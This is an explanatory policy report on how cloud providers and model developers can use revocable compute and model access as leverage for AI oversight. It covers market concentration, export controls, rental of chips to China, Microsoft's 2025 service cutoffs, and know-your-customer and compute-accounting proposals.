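# Cloud and model access as leverage for AI oversight: rented compute that can be cut off, and lock-in from switching costs

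## The layers of the AI stack and what leverage over them means

Most organizations that use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rent both the chips and the models over a network, mainly from a handful of American companies. Unlike a seller, a company that rents out a service can watch how customers use it, set terms for that use, and end it. Governments and AI companies have begun to treat these powers as a way to make AI developers and users follow rules, such as proving who they are or reporting what they train. The threat to end a service works only if the supplier can carry it out and the customer would suffer from it, and both conditions vary greatly between parts of the AI industry.

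### What passes from one layer to the next

The AI stack is made up of the layers an AI service needs: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. AI runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Cloud companies install them in data centers and rent out the computing power, or compute. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use compute to train models, which learn from large amounts of text and other data and store what they learn in numbers called parameters or weights. Other companies, and often the developers themselves, use the models in applications such as chatbots and coding assistants.

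Analysts divide the AI stack in different ways. Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, count training data as a separate layer. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, starts from a common model that puts energy below chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. Four layers are enough to show who can cut off whom.

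Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells its chips outright, so the buyer owns them. A cloud company rents out chips that stay in its own data center. The customer sends in programs and data, gets results back, and pays by the hour or under a longer contract. A hosted model also stays on its supplier's servers. The customer's software sends requests and receives answers through an application programming interface (API), a defined channel between two programs, and the customer usually pays by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the model's parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own chips or rented ones, and the maker cannot take copies back.

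A customer can depend on several of these suppliers at once. The biggest cloud companies also sell access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates by the research institute Epoch AI. If a company uses Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud, either Amazon or Anthropic could therefore cut off its access.

### How few suppliers there are, and where they sit

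Customers worldwide spent $167.7 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. Amazon took 26% of that, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to data from the market tracker Synergy Research Group, reported in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports from the same data that Oracle and China's Alibaba hold 4% each and that SpaceX, which has its own AI laboratory, holds 3%. Amazon's share fell three points in a year while Google's rose three, and younger companies that specialize in renting out AI chips are taking market share from established providers.

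These figures include ordinary storage and web hosting, and AI-specific services make up only about a third of the market. Chip ownership is a closer measure of who could withhold AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of that compute is never rented out, because Meta and Google use a great deal of it themselves.

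Cloud customers are spread more widely around the world than their suppliers. The United States accounts for 44% of the cloud market by geography, according to ServerNews' *Квартальный объём мирового рынка облачных инфраструктур вырос в полтора раза* (2026), which also drew on Synergy's data. The three American leaders hold 61% of the world market, so even if they served every customer in the United States, at least 17% of the world's cloud spending would come from customers abroad who rent from them. As of May 2025, clusters in the United States also had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters, and those in China had 15%, by Epoch AI's count.

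Hosted models come from even fewer companies. Anthropic receives 55% of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business use of AI that draws on a September survey of nearly 400 American executives. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, had earlier polled 100 chief information officers at large companies and found OpenAI first with about 56% of model spending, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Each firm's survey put a company it had invested in first, so the ranking is somewhat suspect, but both surveys show three American companies receiving nearly all the spending.

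Payment records offer a check on investors' surveys. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles payments for businesses, most of them American. In October 2026, 44.8% of those businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceX's AI arm.

Open-weight models account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage, according to Menlo Ventures. Price explains the gap, since a million tokens cost about $0.13 on an open-weight model and about $0.70 on a closed one. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) gives these prices from the Menlo report, along with the makers' nationality. Chinese models account for 89% of American businesses' spending on open-weight models, and Moonshot's Kimi family alone accounts for 61%. American companies thus dominate the closed models, which a supplier can withdraw, while Chinese companies dominate the main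 alternative.

### Oversight, leverage and the choice a customer faces

Oversight of AI means knowing who develops or uses advanced AI and at what scale, and being able to impose conditions on them. This definition draws on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which names three capacities that control over compute can strengthen: visibility into who builds and uses advanced AI, influence over which systems get built and by whom, and enforcement of rules. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute suits this purpose because large clusters are hard to hide, a chip's computing power can be measured, few companies make chips, and an owner can physically keep others away from them. Data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict because people can copy them, but as long as a hosted model's weights stay secret on the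 supplier's servers, the supplier can exclude a customer from the model as surely as from a chip. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls on compute miss small, specialized models with dangerous abilities and can concentrate power in whoever operates the controls.

Leverage is the ability to get someone to accept a condition because losing the service would cost them more. Suppose a cloud company demands that a customer report its large training runs. Let *C* be the cost of complying and *L* the cost of losing the service. The customer accepts when

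*C* < *L*

A customer that is cut off can do without the service or move to another supplier, and *L* is the cost of the cheaper option. Suppose reporting would cost a start-up $200,000 in staff time and exposed secrets. Giving up training would cost it $20 million, but moving to a rival cloud that doesn't require reporting would cost $1 million. Its *L* is $1 million, so it reports. If moving cost only $100,000, the start-up would refuse and leave, even though it needed compute just as badly. The supplier's leverage therefore depends on how hard it is to replace, and the customer's need for compute matters only when no other supplier will step in.

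The customer also has to believe the threat. A threat is credible when the supplier would gain more than it loses by carrying it out. By the time a supplier cuts a customer off, it has already failed to get compliance, so the gain has to come from something else, such as ending a dangerous use, avoiding a fine, or building a reputation for following through. The loss is the revenue from that customer, which varies greatly from one customer to another. Kharazian found that 1% of businesses in Ramp's data account for 80% of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Either developer would lose almost nothing by dropping a typical small customer, but a lot by dropping one of the largest.

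The less likely a customer thinks a cutoff is, the less it will spend to avoid one. If the customer puts the chance of a cutoff at *p*, it accepts only when *C* is less than *p* times *L*. With a one-in-ten chance, the start-up that faces a $1 million move has an expected loss of $100,000, so it will not spend $200,000 to avoid that. A supplier that cannot tell which of its customers broke a rule has the same problem, because customers know they are unlikely to be cut off.

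### Revocability and lock-in

These sums depend on two separate properties of a service, revocability and lock-in. Revocability means that the supplier can end access at any time, and without it the supplier has no cutoff to threaten. Lock-in means that the customer stays because leaving would cost more than a rival's better offer is worth, and it makes *L* large. Either can exist without the other, though people often speak of "dependence" on a supplier without separating them.

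| | The customer can switch easily | The customer is locked in |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier can end access | A business that calls a hosted model and already pays a rival developer | A business whose data and software sit in one cloud and rely on that cloud's own tools |
| The supplier has no access to end | A business that runs a downloaded open-weight model | A business that owns Nvidia chips and has written its software for them |

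Providers can easily withdraw hosted models, but many customers have a replacement at hand. In the Andreessen Horowitz poll, 81% of the companies used three or more model families. In Ramp's figures for October 2026, 56.8% of businesses paid for AI, and the shares that paid Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% paid both. That is half of the businesses that paid for AI. These figures don't measure how heavily a business relies on each supplier, and a company whose engineers work all day in one developer's coding tool may find the other's a poor substitute. Still, The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) quotes Kharazian, who wrote in the spring that "the pace of development overrides the typical forces of vendor stickiness".

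Cloud customers more often face both a supplier who can end access and high switching costs. Gambacorta and Shreeti list the barriers to leaving as egress fees (charges for moving data out), proprietary software, and the bundling of cloud services with other products. A threat to end access is strongest at this layer because the customer can lose the service overnight and needs much longer to replace it.

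Businesses that own Nvidia chips face lock-in, but Nvidia cannot cut off their access to those chips. Nvidia supplies its chips with CUDA, a programming platform that has become the industry standard, and Gambacorta and Shreeti count the cost of switching away from it among the reasons rivals have struggled. This switching cost gives Nvidia power over what its customers buy next and what they pay. But a business that runs the chips in its own building can ignore Nvidia's demands for as long as the chips meet its needs. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has even more freedom, because the model's developer cannot recall the copy and the business can easily download comparable models.

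### Who can hold the leverage

Model developers can set conditions for the businesses and individuals who use their hosted models, and cloud companies can set conditions for everyone who rents their machines, including model developers. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). Developers have worked to spread this dependence across several suppliers. Gambacorta and Shreeti described contracts that tied OpenAI exclusively to Microsoft's cloud, but Epoch AI now lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Google therefore rents compute to Anthropic even though Anthropic outsells it in hosted models.

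A government can exert leverage through any of these companies, and its demands can carry more weight than theirs because it can bind them all. A customer that refuses a condition from Anthropic can go to OpenAI. If Washington imposed the same condition on every American developer, it would cover the companies that receive 95% of API spending in Menlo's figures, and the remaining alternatives would mostly be Chinese open-weight models. A fine for disobeying can also make it cheaper for a company to cut off a customer than to keep serving it.

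A map of suppliers doesn't fully show which government can do this. Liu and Turobov distinguish the activities of companies headquartered in a country from activities on its soil. In their map of the supply chain, Swiss companies hold nine positions but Swiss territory hosts one, while Vietnam has one position through its companies and four on its territory. Neither kind of link alone gives a government control. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue that a state can more easily impose its rules on data centers within its borders, because other states may contest its attempts to enforce law abroad. They counted the cloud regions (clusters of data centers) of six large providers in October 2023 and found them in only 39 countries, so most governments had none to regulate. Only 30 of the 39 had regions with GPUs.

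Besides its companies and data centers, the United States can use export controls, which are legal restrictions on sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. The sender must often get a government license first. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, runs the controls on commercial items, including AI chips. Its rules, the Export Administration Regulations, still apply after an item leaves the country, including when it is reexported from one foreign country to another or transferred within one, as the bureau's *Determine what is subject to the EAR* explains. According to the bureau, whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will use it and for what. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes a long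 struggle to balance national security against the competitiveness of American exporters. In striking that balance, the government weighs what it would cost to carry out a threat.

US export controls on chips can affect which chips cloud providers offer in a country. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 27 cloud regions with GPUs in mainland China, more than in the United States, but none offered Nvidia's H100, which was then the most powerful chip for training common AI models and which the controls kept out of China. The controls explain only part of this pattern, since the Netherlands was the only country outside the United States with a region that had H100s. The ban on shipping the chip to China also didn't settle whether Chinese developers could rent it in data centers elsewhere. The US government was then still considering whether to restrict such rentals.

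## Why rented compute can be cut off and a sold chip cannot

An export control takes effect when a chip ships. After delivery the buyer has the chip, and neither the seller nor the seller's government can switch it off. A cloud company keeps the chip and rents out its use, so it can cut off the customer at any time. In late 2023 the US Department of Commerce asked the public whether and how it should regulate such rentals, which the industry calls "infrastructure as a service" (IaaS). Heim and Egan (2023) responded with *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, which compares selling chips with renting out computing power.

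### Four points of control

Heim, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Egan, then at Harvard, asked what a government could control when compute is rented and when chips are sold.

| What a government may want to control | Sold chip | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries get access | Only the first destination | Yes, if the provider checks where its customers are |
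| Who uses the compute | Only the first buyer | Yes, if the provider verifies its customers' identities |
| What they use it for | No | Partly, because the provider can see how much compute each customer uses |
| Changes after delivery | No | Yes, at any time |

American export rules still bind a chip's owner after delivery, so if the government finds out that someone has passed a chip to a banned buyer, it can punish them. But the chip keeps working for whoever has it. Researchers were studying mechanisms inside chips that might one day enforce limits on users, so Heim and Egan wrote only that chips offered no control over their use "at this stage".

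These gaps make chip controls blunt. *The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, criticizes the American ban for covering every buyer in China, even those with harmless commercial uses. Heim and Egan explain why a government that controls only shipments has little choice but to impose such a broad ban. A few advanced chips would not give a Chinese company abilities that China lacks, but many small purchases can end up in one large cluster. A cloud company can rent a few chips to a customer and refuse to rent it more. The customer cannot move the rented chips into a larger cluster, and can only try to get around the limit by spreading its work over several providers.

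The first two rows of the cloud column hold only if the provider runs know-your-customer checks on who its customers are and who owns them. The third row is weaker than it looks, because a provider usually can't tell what a customer's project is for. It bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how much compute a customer has used, and heavy use suggests a large AI project. Customers can state a purpose, but Heim and Egan concede that a provider will find it hard to verify, and some providers sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to look inside a customer's machines. The last row doesn't depend on any of this, because a provider can stop serving an account without knowing who is behind it or what they are doing.

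### What a provider does to restrict a customer

A cloud customer works through an account, which lists the people and programs allowed to act for the customer. Each proves its identity with a credential, such as a password or a secret key that software sends with every request. When the provider disables the credentials, its servers reject new requests within minutes. Machines that are already running may continue, so the provider has to stop them separately.

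A quota is a milder tool that limits how many machines of each type a customer may run at once. Providers set quotas routinely because AI chips are scarce. Heim and Egan noted in 2023 that anyone who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. By refusing to raise a quota, a provider can keep a customer from expanding without interrupting its existing work.

If the provider stops the machines, everything in their working memory is lost, and the provider can rent the chips to someone else. A developer in the middle of a training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Developers save checkpoints often because hardware fails, so they may lose only a few hours of work. The checkpoint's location matters more, because a developer with a copy on its own disks can resume as soon as it finds other chips, while one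 whose only copy is in the provider's storage has to start again.

Providers can also cut off access when a customer's metered use reaches a set limit. Heim and Egan proposed this for training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold from an executive order that President Biden had just signed and President Trump later revoked. They estimated that such a run would take 48,000 Nvidia H100 chips 60 days, or about 69 million chip-hours, and cost $346 million at an assumed $5 an hour. The provider would receive warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold. At a steady pace, the warnings would come on days 30 and 48, leaving the provider 30 days and then 12 to finish checking the customer. If the customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would end its access. But bills show only total use, so the provider cannot tell from them whether all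 69 million hours went into one model.

Stored data also gives the provider leverage over the customer. A provider that suspends an account can lock the files in it and keep them for as long as the contract allows before deleting them. During that time the customer can't read its own records, even if it has found another provider to run its software.

A customer that is cut off keeps whatever it copied out beforehand, and trained models are easy to copy. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. A developer that copies its weights out when training ends can lose its account the next day and still have the model. It will need chips to run the model, but far fewer than it needed for training if it has only a modest number of users. A cut-off therefore does the most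 damage during a training run, or to a company that serves many users from rented machines.

### How often a supplier gets the chance

A company that buys 10,000 AI chips can run whatever it likes on them, and the seller can't refuse to supply it again until it needs replacements. Owners replace their chips every three to four years, according to RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025). A company that rents 10,000 chips by the month has to renew 36 to 48 times over the same period, and each time the provider can change the terms or decline without breaking an agreement.

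Repetition makes even a weak threat add up. Suppose the renter puts the chance of a refusal at 1% for each renewal. The chance of at least one refusal in 36 renewals is then

1 − 0.99<sup>36</sup> ≈ 30%

and over 48 renewals it is about 38%. A customer that plans three years ahead has far more reason to comply than one that thinks only about next month. But the monthly renter can also leave at every renewal, and if another provider has 10,000 chips free, it will not accept much to avoid a refusal.

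Customers of this size often sign long reservations instead. Much of the AI compute now going into Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years, according to Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article. If such a contract has no early exit, the provider must wait 60 to 84 months before it can stop supplying the customer without breaking the contract, which is longer than the chip seller must wait. The provider still has the machines and could cut off access at any time, but it would break the contract and lose the income. Tan reports that China's Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. If the provider ended that deal, it would have to replace income of $80,000 per chip.

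How easily a provider can cut off a customer with reserved compute depends on the contract's termination clause, which can leave the customer closer to a monthly renter or to a chip owner. If the provider may suspend service for a breach of its rules, it can cut off a customer the day they break them, even on a seven-year contract. If the clause covers changes in the law, a government can end the contract by issuing a rule. If the provider may end the contract without cause at 30 days' notice, a long contract gives the customer little more protection than a monthly one.

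Customers with enough bargaining power can have such clauses removed. Israel appears to have done so in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 for an initial seven years. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republished a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, describes leaked documents from Israel's finance ministry. According to the documents, the two companies may not restrict Israel's use of their services, even if it violates their terms, and face legal action and heavy financial penalties if they do. Google declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted. If the documents are accurate, both companies can physically cut off Israel as easily as any other customer but have given up the right to do so.

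### Three disputes over Microsoft's services

The best-documented recent cases all involve Microsoft and date from 2025. They mostly concern storage, email and office software, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen to a company that rents AI chips for training.

On August 6 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and it announced a review on August 15. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specified subscriptions of a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense, including some cloud storage and AI services. The ministry kept its other Microsoft services. Smith wrote that the company had never opened the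 customer's files and that its reviewers had worked from Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not reach because of its privacy commitments. Without the newspaper's report, Microsoft might not have known it had reason to act. The company also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, according to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*.

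Microsoft announced the block fifty days after the newspaper's first report, which gave the customer time to move its data. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint from The Guardian, puts the store of calls at up to 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data center. The unit appears to have moved it out of the country in early August, within days of the first report. Moving all 8,000 terabytes in a week would take a steady 106 gigabits per second, so the unit either had a very fast connection or moved less data. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put the data on Amazon's cloud.

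By May 2026, Israeli defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google, according to estimates in *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*, from the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Globes also reported that Microsoft and the ministry both wanted to renew their contract at the end of the year, on a smaller scale. Microsoft's action ended its own part in storing the calls, but probably not the surveillance, because the customer had time to save its data and could turn to two rivals whose contract seems to rule out the step Microsoft took.

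Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, had less warning. The European Union sanctioned it on July 18, 2025, and Microsoft then suspended services to the company, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Employees lost their Outlook email and Teams messaging. Sources told Reuters that the cut-off began on a Tuesday, apparently July 22, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* (2025), which carries an Indian news agency's account, dates it to Monday, July 28. The earlier date is more plausible, because the Delhi High Court had issued notice on Nayara's lawsuit by the end of that Monday.

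Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, which could carry new messages but could not retrieve the old ones from Microsoft's cloud. Nayara complained that Microsoft was withholding Nayara's own data and software it had fully paid for, and that neither American nor Indian law required this. Microsoft restored everything at 10:00 on Wednesday, July 30, shortly before the court was due to hear the case, and said it was talking with the EU about continuing service. The outage lasted two days or eight, depending on which start date is right. Nayara was also cutting output at its refinery then, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes that to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

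The third case is in dispute. President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, on February 6, 2025. According to JusticeInfo, a news site on international justice, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to a Microsoft email account and had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Smith replied that Microsoft had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His denial concerns the court as a customer, not Khan's individual account. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reports that Microsoft stayed in contact with the court while the account was disconnected. Both sides agree that Khan lost the account, but it isn't clear from the public record whether Microsoft or the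 court made that decision. A provider's customer can be an organization with thousands of users, and American sanctions on one user may leave the organization to choose between that person's access and everyone else's.

### Renting to China instead of selling

In August 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Supporters argued that the sales earned money and kept China dependent on American technology, and that refusing to sell would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. RAND answered that renting would bring the same benefits and add control. Nvidia would sell its chips to American cloud companies, which would rent them to Chinese customers, so American businesses would earn money twice from each chip. The provider could shut off access if the customer turned out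 to have military links or if relations between the countries worsened, and each renewal would be a new chance to bargain. Rented compute would also be harder to pass on to someone else than a chip.

According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, Chinese companies such as Huawei are working to make CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, run on other chips, so Nvidia's software hold on Chinese buyers may not last. On this view, Washington would get more durable leverage from renting out compute or exporting American models and applications.

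The administration nevertheless continued to allow sales, and by December 2025 it had approved exports of the more powerful H200 to China (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) accepts such sales as long as the United States keeps more total compute than China. Its proposal would limit how far China can catch up, but would give Washington no way to withdraw chips already sold.

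Renting out compute also has a drawback, because the customer gets to use it. The compute China reportedly rents could raise its access to compute by at least 60% in 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Washington could end those rentals, but Chinese developers would keep the models they had already trained. Tan adds that the United States can use this leverage "only once". That seems to conflict with RAND's account of repeated bargaining, although a government could threaten a cut-off at many renewals and carry it out at one.

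RAND's argument also depends on American companies keeping the chips. Tan describes a different arrangement, in which Chinese customers rent from data centers in other countries. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has been using about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, and Tencent's supplier is Japanese. When Nvidia sells chips to a foreign provider, the provider can cut off its customers, but Washington can only put legal pressure on the provider. As of May 2026, according to Tan, Commerce's export bureau had the authority to attach conditions on remote use to export licenses for such chips but had not used it.

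Two years before RAND made its case for renting, CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), which CNAS also published, advised the United States not to try to keep all of China off the cloud. It said a countrywide block "does not appear feasible and may have adverse consequences". The main difficulty was legal. The Commerce Department's export bureau regarded cloud access as a service, while its rules covered goods, software and technology. It also regarded the customer as the exporter, so it could not require the cloud company to get a license. The only tool left was a set of controls on "U.S. persons" (American citizens anywhere, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the United States), which let the government forbid them to knowingly support certain activities abroad.

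These controls mostly did not apply to foreign providers. CSET gave the example of a French company that rents out machines in Indonesia. If no U.S. person took part in a sale to a Chinese customer, the U.S. government had no authority over it, and a provider that did employ Americans could take them off its China sales team. No U.S. ally had a similar legal tool. The United States would therefore have been restricting its own cloud companies while their foreign rivals took the business.

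In a comment to Commerce's export bureau, CSET (2024) described further drawbacks of a ban. Chinese customers could rent elsewhere, since Yotta, an Indian cloud company, had ordered 16,000 H100s and planned to buy another 16,000. A ban would also give Chinese chip designers a larger home market, and the US government would lose information about what Chinese developers were doing on American machines. CSET judged at the time that few Chinese companies were renting controlled chips from American providers, and that a ban would bring little benefit. That assessment has held up poorly. By 2026, Tan writes, Alibaba and ByteDance seemed to be training their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

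CSET thought narrower limits were more practical. In December 2022 Congress had given Commerce's export bureau authority over U.S. persons who support foreign military, security or intelligence services, and the bureau could have used it against particular Chinese users. Heim and Egan likewise opposed a ban on all of China. They wanted providers to deny large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, the U.S. government's list of foreign organizations under special export restrictions, and to keep the wider cut-off in reserve because a provider can apply it quickly.

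Even a narrow limit requires someone to identify the user. CSET called it nearly impossible to be confident that any Chinese company is purely commercial, partly because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology. Cloud companies also had no duty to find out who or where their customers were. Under controls on U.S. persons, a provider would be liable only if the government later discovered that the provider had knowingly served a forbidden customer, so providers that asked no questions ran less legal risk than those that did.

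## How cloud providers identify customers and enforce rules on them

If the law required cloud providers to identify their customers, they could no longer legally attract business by asking no questions. American banks have had such a duty for decades. They must establish who a customer is and who owns it, monitor its activity, and report anything suspicious to the government. Since 2023 researchers have proposed that companies renting out AI chips run similar know-your-customer checks. These would help keep out banned customers and give regulators a source of information about AI developers other than the developers themselves.

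### Four roles for a provider

Regulators often rely on private companies that deal directly with the people being regulated. Airlines, for example, verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse to let some people board. Heim, Fist and colleagues argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that compute providers could do similar work for AI, as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

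As a securer, a provider protects the models and data on its machines from theft. Providers already guard their buildings, update their hardware and run firewalls, while customers look after their own staff and passwords. Heim and colleagues consider these measures enough against opportunistic attackers but not against government-backed hacking groups. Theft matters for oversight because anyone who steals a model's weights can run them on chips the provider doesn't control.

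Record keeping means recording who customers are and how much compute they use. Providers already do most of this for billing. A government could use the totals to track the growth of AI, and after an accident investigators could use the records to identify who trained the model involved. Heim and colleagues would often let providers keep the details private until a law or warrant required them to disclose them.

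A provider acting as a verifier compares what a customer has declared with what the customer's machines are doing. Suppose a developer says it is training several models, each too small to fall under a reporting rule. The provider can check whether the chips seem to be working on one large job instead, ask for an explanation, and tell the regulator if the answer doesn't account for the activity.

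Enforcement can mean refusing compute to a customer, slowing or stopping its work, or fining it. Providers can easily close an account, but they can't pick out one dangerous model among a customer's programs without looking at the customer's code. They can also write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce those. Microsoft enforced its terms against the Israeli intelligence unit, but only after journalists had checked how the unit was using its services.

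### A know-your-customer scheme, step by step

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how the checks might work. They would apply only above a threshold of compute, so ordinary customers would be unaffected. The paper suggests the amount used to train the strongest models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of developers would have reached it. The government would review the threshold regularly, since it may need to be lowered as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute, or raised if society gets better at coping with such models.

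The provider would usually know in advance which customers would cross the threshold, because orders that large go through its sales team. Egan and Heim expected most customers to use either far less than the threshold or far more, so the warnings at 50% and 80% would matter only for the few whose use rises gradually.

A customer approaching the threshold would then have to prove its identity by supplying its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of directors and board members. It would also have to name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control it. American rules count anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it as a beneficial owner. The provider would collect each of these people's birth date, nationality, home address and government identity number, and check them against official registries. It would also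 ask what the compute was for and whether the customer planned to rent it to others.

Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to report their owners to the Treasury would make front companies easier to spot. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so cloud providers can rely on the requirement much less than Egan and Heim expected.

Next, the provider would check the customer against a government list of warning signs. Some are simple matches, such as a name on a sanctions list or the Entity List. Others require judgment, such as a board with significant ties to a country of concern, funding from an unclear source, or large data flows to such a country. Another sign is a request for much more compute than the leading models need. The most ambitious legitimate developers would also trigger this sign, so it can only be a reason to look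 more closely.

The provider would report customers that match a high-risk profile to a new unit in the Commerce Department. A report would not by itself end the customer's access, but separate rules would require providers to refuse some customers. Egan and Heim proposed one rule that would forbid providers from supplying compute above the threshold to companies on the Entity List without a license. The government could later add others, such as requiring developers to follow certain safety practices before they get the chips. The unit could also direct a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the scheme's rules. Providers would keep records of the customers they served and refused, and would repeat the assessment if a customer's use no longer matched its stated purpose.

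Egan and Heim also wanted the checks to confirm that a legal entity is responsible for every large account, so that an AI system could not rent machines for itself.

The history of banking suggests that such a scheme would fail without penalties. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but it also led customers to try harder to avoid being reported. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring.

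### Counting operations

To apply a threshold, a provider has to estimate how many operations a customer's chips have performed. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. In its simplest form it multiplies four numbers:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, about 10<sup>15</sup> for Nvidia's H100. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips reach on average. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

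Take a customer that rents 20,000 H100s and runs them at 40% utilization, the figure implied by Heim and Egan's estimate of what a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes. The cluster performs

20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second

The cluster performs about 6.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day, so it reaches 10<sup>26</sup> after 145 days. With chips twice as fast, it would take 72 days.

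The result depends heavily on utilization, which doesn't appear on the bill. The same cluster would reach the threshold in 170 days at 34% utilization, the figure Heim and colleagues use, but in only 58 days at 100%. If a customer rents the cluster for 40 days, the provider can be sure the customer stayed below the threshold, because even at full utilization the chips would have performed only 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. After 100 days, the provider can't tell from the bill alone, because the total would be 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> at full utilization but 6.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> at 40%.

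Published estimates are also rough. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By the formula, that cluster would pass the threshold after 57 days and reach about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> by day 90.

A provider can replace the assumed utilization with measurements. Chips contain counters that record how much work they do, and they use much more power when busy than when idle. These readings give a more accurate total for the customer but don't show how much went into each model. Developers run many experiments before and alongside a final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use can be two to four times what the final run takes. A customer that has used 10<sup>26</sup> operations may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

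### What a provider's records leave out

| Records | What the provider can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as names, payment cards and internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Whether the claim is true, since customers can fake much of this |
| Bills, with the type and number of chips and the hours of use | The most operations the customer can have performed | What the work was for, whether it was one job or several, and what the customer ran elsewhere |
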